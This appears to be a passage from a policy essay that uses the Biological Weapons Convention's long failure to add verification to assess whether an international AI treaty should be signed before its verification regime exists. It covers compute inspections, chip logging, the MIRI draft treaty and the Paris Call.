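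Early warning would require more inspections. Shavit's 90% chance of detection applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot saved before a run passes the limit could belong to a legal run. Inspectors may also find the evidence up to 30 days after training has ended. Daley objects that detection after someone has trained and copied a model "provides information, not a warning." Shavit proposes designing the inspections to catch runs at a fraction of the real limit, but setting that threshold at a tenth of the limit would require ten times as many inspections.

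The estimate of 232 is a minimum for other reasons. It leaves out the staff who would check training transcripts, visit chip factories and interview developers. It also assumes that the chip directory is complete and that every chip in it keeps logs, although many older chips lack the necessary security features.

### Does the BWC's small staff explain its weakness?

An AI inspectorate of a few hundred people would be an ordinary size for arms control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the chemical weapons organisation has about 100 inspectors, and that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The BWC's support unit is far smaller, with three full-time staff according to case studies by Wasil and colleagues. It may have grown a little, since the BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* lists five of the unit's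 officers and one intern as serving at that meeting.

Cost is unlikely to stop governments from hiring more inspectors. Coe and Vaynman consider the cost of inspectors "typically negligible" compared with the costs of arming and conflict. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the two larger agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, so 232 of them would cost at most about $30 million a year in salaries. Recruitment could be harder, since senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Judging whether a training transcript is genuine might require engineers like these, though checking a chip for tampering may not.

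The BWC's lack of staff can't explain its failure to detect Biopreparat. Members created the support unit in 2006, fifteen years after the Soviet programme ended, and gave it administrative work. With 300 employees and the same mandate, the unit could process reports faster and perhaps analyse them, but it still couldn't enter a laboratory. CBW Events reported that members discussed the unit's future size in 2025 but reached no conclusion because they hadn't yet agreed which extra tasks to give it.

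A mandate doesn't guarantee enough money, either. The chemical weapons inspectorate has strong legal powers, yet inflation eroded its budget for more than a decade before members approved a significant increase for 2024–2025, according to the OPCW (2025). By late 2025, CBW Events noted, BWC members had not properly considered their unit's annual report or budget since the 2022 review conference, because Russia's objections over the role of observers had kept them from adopting rules of procedure. That December they again failed to adopt the rules, and ended a planned three-day meeting on its first day.

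## Can an agreement be signed first and given verification later?

Members of the BWC have been trying to add verification to it since 1991. The Cold War was ending, and the Gulf War had just drawn attention to Iraq's biological weapons, so inspections looked more achievable than they had in 1972. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) describe these efforts in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Two of the three took part in the negotiations.

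### From 21 measures to 1,222 brackets

At a review conference in 1991, members created a group of government experts, VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The experts examined 21 measures, from scanning scientific publications to interviewing staff on site. They reported in 1993 that combinations of these measures would strengthen the treaty, but warned that some of the technology was immature or hard to buy.

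VEREX did not draft any treaty text. In 1994 members gave that task to the Ad Hoc Group, which met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. The group negotiated a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, that was to cover definitions, better annual reports, checks on compliance and cooperation in peaceful biology. According to Revill, negotiators envisaged an organisation of about 250 people that would carry out about 100 visits and inspections a year for $30 million.

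Delegations agreed that somebody should be able to investigate suspected violations, but they argued bitterly over the rules. They put disputed wording in square brackets, and Revill and colleagues counted more than 1,200 pairs of brackets in a late draft. In 2001 the chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text. On 25 July the United States rejected it and said that no changes could make it acceptable.

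Wasil and colleagues incorrectly write that the United States rejected VEREX's proposed protocol. The rejected text came from the Ad Hoc Group's chair, eight years after VEREX had finished. The mistake matters for AI because it confuses a completed technical study with a political negotiation that failed to reach agreement. AI researchers who solve the technical problems of verification will have done only the equivalent of VEREX's work, and the political negotiation will remain.

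### What the United States objected to

Wasil and colleagues also give two American reasons for the rejection: the protocol would not catch cheats, and it would expose companies' proprietary information. Ambassador Donald Mahley gave both in the speech announcing the decision, the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and Mahley also said the protocol would put secret information about it at risk. Wasil and colleagues leave out this reason, but UNIDIR's history includes it.

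The omission affects how to read the first reason, which Wasil and colleagues support with Mahley's warning about undeclared facilities. That warning comes from the part of his speech about biodefence, where he went on to say that rules broad enough to cover all biodefence work would make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable". So he was objecting both to a gap in the rules and to broadening the rules to close it.

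Mahley had a better argument about numbers. The precursors of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, so the chemical treaty could require states to declare every plant and accept regular inspections. He said the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of biological facilities that might matter, and that the list would keep changing. The protocol would have covered an almost random selection of these facilities, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those. Most visits would also have gone to countries that were unlikely to be cheating.

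Shavit's proposed inspections of AI chips also rely on random samples, but he would draw them from a directory meant to list every advanced chip. Mahley's objection would apply to that scheme only to the extent that the directory was incomplete.

It is hard to say how close the protocol came to success. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that in the two days before Mahley spoke, delegates speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed the chair's text as the basis for final decisions. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, cites an official in Geneva who said that no country at the session other than the United States opposed it. Americans disagreed about whether the Clinton administration would also have refused. Secretary of State Colin Powell said it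 probably would have, while Elisa Harris, who had coordinated its policy on biological weapons, said it would have "embraced" the protocol.

Revill and colleagues are more doubtful that agreement was near. Other major powers shared some of the American concerns, and in May China, Iran and five other states had asked to return to the bracketed draft. Many governments that accepted the chair's text as a basis for decisions might still have fought over its details. But one powerful member's refusal was clearly enough to stop the talks. The remaining delegations couldn't even agree on a report of the session, because they were split over whether it should blame the United States.

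### A new working group and a promise of AI

Members did not formally discuss verification again for about twenty years. In 2022 they created a working group on strengthening the treaty, with verification as one of its seven topics. By December 2025 the group's draft report included the idea of creating another group to develop verification measures and possibly make some of them legally binding. Members did not finish the report that month and scheduled three more week-long sessions for 2026, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

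NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the August session made some progress on a system for reviewing new science, but that members remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that when the last session opened on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance. The group's recommendations are due to go to a review conference in 2027. If members create the new verification group, it will take up a task that VEREX began in 1991.

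The United States had meanwhile appeared to change its position. In September 2025, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly a US-led effort to enforce the treaty, using AI to check compliance in a way "that everyone can trust." *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant." Fluegel thought other members should take advantage of US interest in verification after decades of resistance, though he did not expect AI to solve the problem.

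Little followed. The Trench found no document explaining the plan, and the United States submitted no working paper to the December session. It held a lunchtime event instead, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification in his closing paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The speakers then sidestepped an audience member's questions about how AI could be made ready for use in verification.

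Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a possible system in which software could compare a member's annual reports with its scientific papers, budgets and purchases, and flag oddities such as a busy laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. A human analyst would review each flag, and a government could then raise the matter under Article V. One problem is that members keep most of their annual reports from the public, so software trained on public data would scrutinise open countries more closely than secretive ones.

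Better software could give governments grounds for suspicion, but no right to send anyone to the laboratory.

### The case for signing first

Supporters of an early AI agreement can point to the BWC's existence. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 and now supported by more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses of AI and which behaviours by AI systems to prohibit. Its organisers say that the BWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, both negotiated during the Cold War, prove that hostile states can cooperate.

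When the organisers announced the call on an online forum, one reader replied that the BWC was a poor example. The reader quoted a blog post pointing out that the treaty had no verification, that the Soviet Union had expanded its weapons programme soon after signing, and that the United States had already destroyed its own offensive weapons. An organiser answered that they knew about this problem and had mentioned verification and enforcement in their text because of it. He thought an agency that could inspect AI companies would help a great deal, and offered to see whether they could add a caveat.

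That is a fair answer about the proposal itself, since the call is for red lines that are "clear and verifiable", but the historical argument is still weak. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required the United States to give up something it had already given up. An AI agreement would require governments to forgo systems that they and their companies are spending heavily to build. The BWC offers some encouragement because it shows that rivals can sign a ban, but it is little evidence that they would accept or keep a ban that required a real sacrifice.

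A better argument for signing early is that a treaty can establish that an activity is illegitimate even when nobody can check for it. Mahley reaffirmed the ban on biological weapons in the same speech where he rejected the protocol. In December 2026, Guterres credited the treaty with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years, though nobody can measure how much it contributed. The BWC also requires each member to enforce the ban at home, and a similar rule for AI could restrain companies in countries whose governments meant to comply.

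A treaty also gives its members a place to negotiate verification. VEREX, the Ad Hoc Group and the current working group all grew out of BWC conferences. Verification technology can also improve after a treaty is signed. The commercial satellite images that VEREX considered showed details no smaller than 5 to 10 metres, while Revill put the figure at 30 centimetres in 2023. Many tools for verifying AI agreements are unfinished, and governments that wait for all of them might sign too late to prevent the harm they fear.

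The superpowers first limited their missiles without inspectors and added inspections later. But each side could count the other's silos by satellite, so it had good evidence about compliance from the beginning. The BWC had no reliable way to check compliance. An AI agreement signed soon would fall somewhere in between, because satellites can find large data centres but can't show what the chips inside are computing.

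### What the delay can cost

A government that trusts an unverified treaty may be less watchful than it should be. BWC membership has been weak evidence of compliance, since the Soviet Union violated the treaty without ever leaving it. A secret violator doesn't need to leave, and leaving would be awkward because Article XIII requires a withdrawing member to give its reasons to the other members and the Security Council.

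Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, New START required inspections. Russia's refusal to allow them hurt the treaty, but the United States knew about the refusal. Without the requirement, Russia could have stayed in the treaty and left the United States unsure whether it was complying.

Weak verification can also make honest states look dishonest. According to the blog post that the forum reader quoted, some former Soviet biologists said intelligence officers had told them the United States was probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification would otherwise be pointless. The reader could not confirm all of the post's claims, and people who worked on an illegal programme have a motive to say they thought everyone did it. The reasoning is still plausible. The United States had given up its offensive weapons, but the treaty gave it no accepted way to prove that to the Soviet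 Union.

Signing first also weakens the bargaining position of governments that want inspections. Before a treaty exists, they can refuse to limit themselves unless their rivals let inspectors in. Once everyone has accepted the limits, a state that dislikes inspections already has its rivals' promises and no longer has to accept inspections to get them. The supporters of inspection could threaten to leave, but in the BWC that would have meant abandoning a ban they wanted to keep. The negotiating forum that makes an early treaty attractive can therefore also let one reluctant state hold up everyone else.

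Delaying verification also creates a hardware problem for AI. Shavit warns that chips sold without secure logging features may be impossible to retrofit, and every year of delay adds more of these chips.

Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and old chips stay in use. If governments sign a treaty now and take three years to agree on logging features, chips sold without those features during the three years will provide seven-eighths of the world's AI computing power by the end. Once all new chips have the features, the same growth will reduce the share without them to a half after one year and an eighth after three.

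An eighth could be far too much. At the chip speed Shavit assumes, about 3,900 Nvidia H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP (computing operations) in a month. The world stock in his example is equivalent to 30 million H100s, so a violator would need about one in every 7,800. If governments raised the limit over time, old chips would become less useful for breaking it, but under a fixed limit they would remain dangerous until they wore out. Governments might therefore do well to require logging features on new chips before agreeing on any limit, the reverse of the order the BWC's members chose.

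### Building verification in from the start

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty on preventing superintelligence. Unlike the BWC, it would set up monitoring in the same treaty as the ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor it. Because this rule controls where chips are kept, it would cover legacy chips whatever features they have.

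The threshold is low so that somebody with one unmonitored group of chips just under it could not break the limit quickly. At Shavit's assumed speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But inspectors would have to find groups as small as 17 chips, which could fit in an ordinary office. The design relies much less on trust in its members than the BWC does, and it requires them to give far more access before any limit takes effect.

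Demanding that access could prevent an agreement. In 1964 the American demand for inspections helped to defeat the proposed freeze on missiles, and a similar demand might have prevented the BWC. But negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention included verification before states signed it in the early 1990s, just as BWC members were starting to look for a way to add verification to their own treaty. Only the chemical treaty got inspectors, which looks like strong evidence for agreeing on verification before signing.

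The chemical and biotechnology industries also behaved differently. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, who worked on the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq. He thought that chemical companies accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" about their role in making weapons, while the biotechnology industry felt none and never accepted routine inspection. If he is right, inspectors would have struggled to get access to biotechnology companies whenever governments had asked, and the attitude of AI companies may matter as much as whether governments agree on verification before or after signing.

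Some of those companies have already made a promise about outside checks. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

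Both superpowers joined the BWC at the start and accepted an absolute ban, and its members have spent decades looking for a way to check compliance. Signatories of the Paris Call have made a loose commitment to testing but have not agreed on a limit to test against. If an outside tester found a company's model dangerous, the company could still release it without breaking any limit in the agreement.
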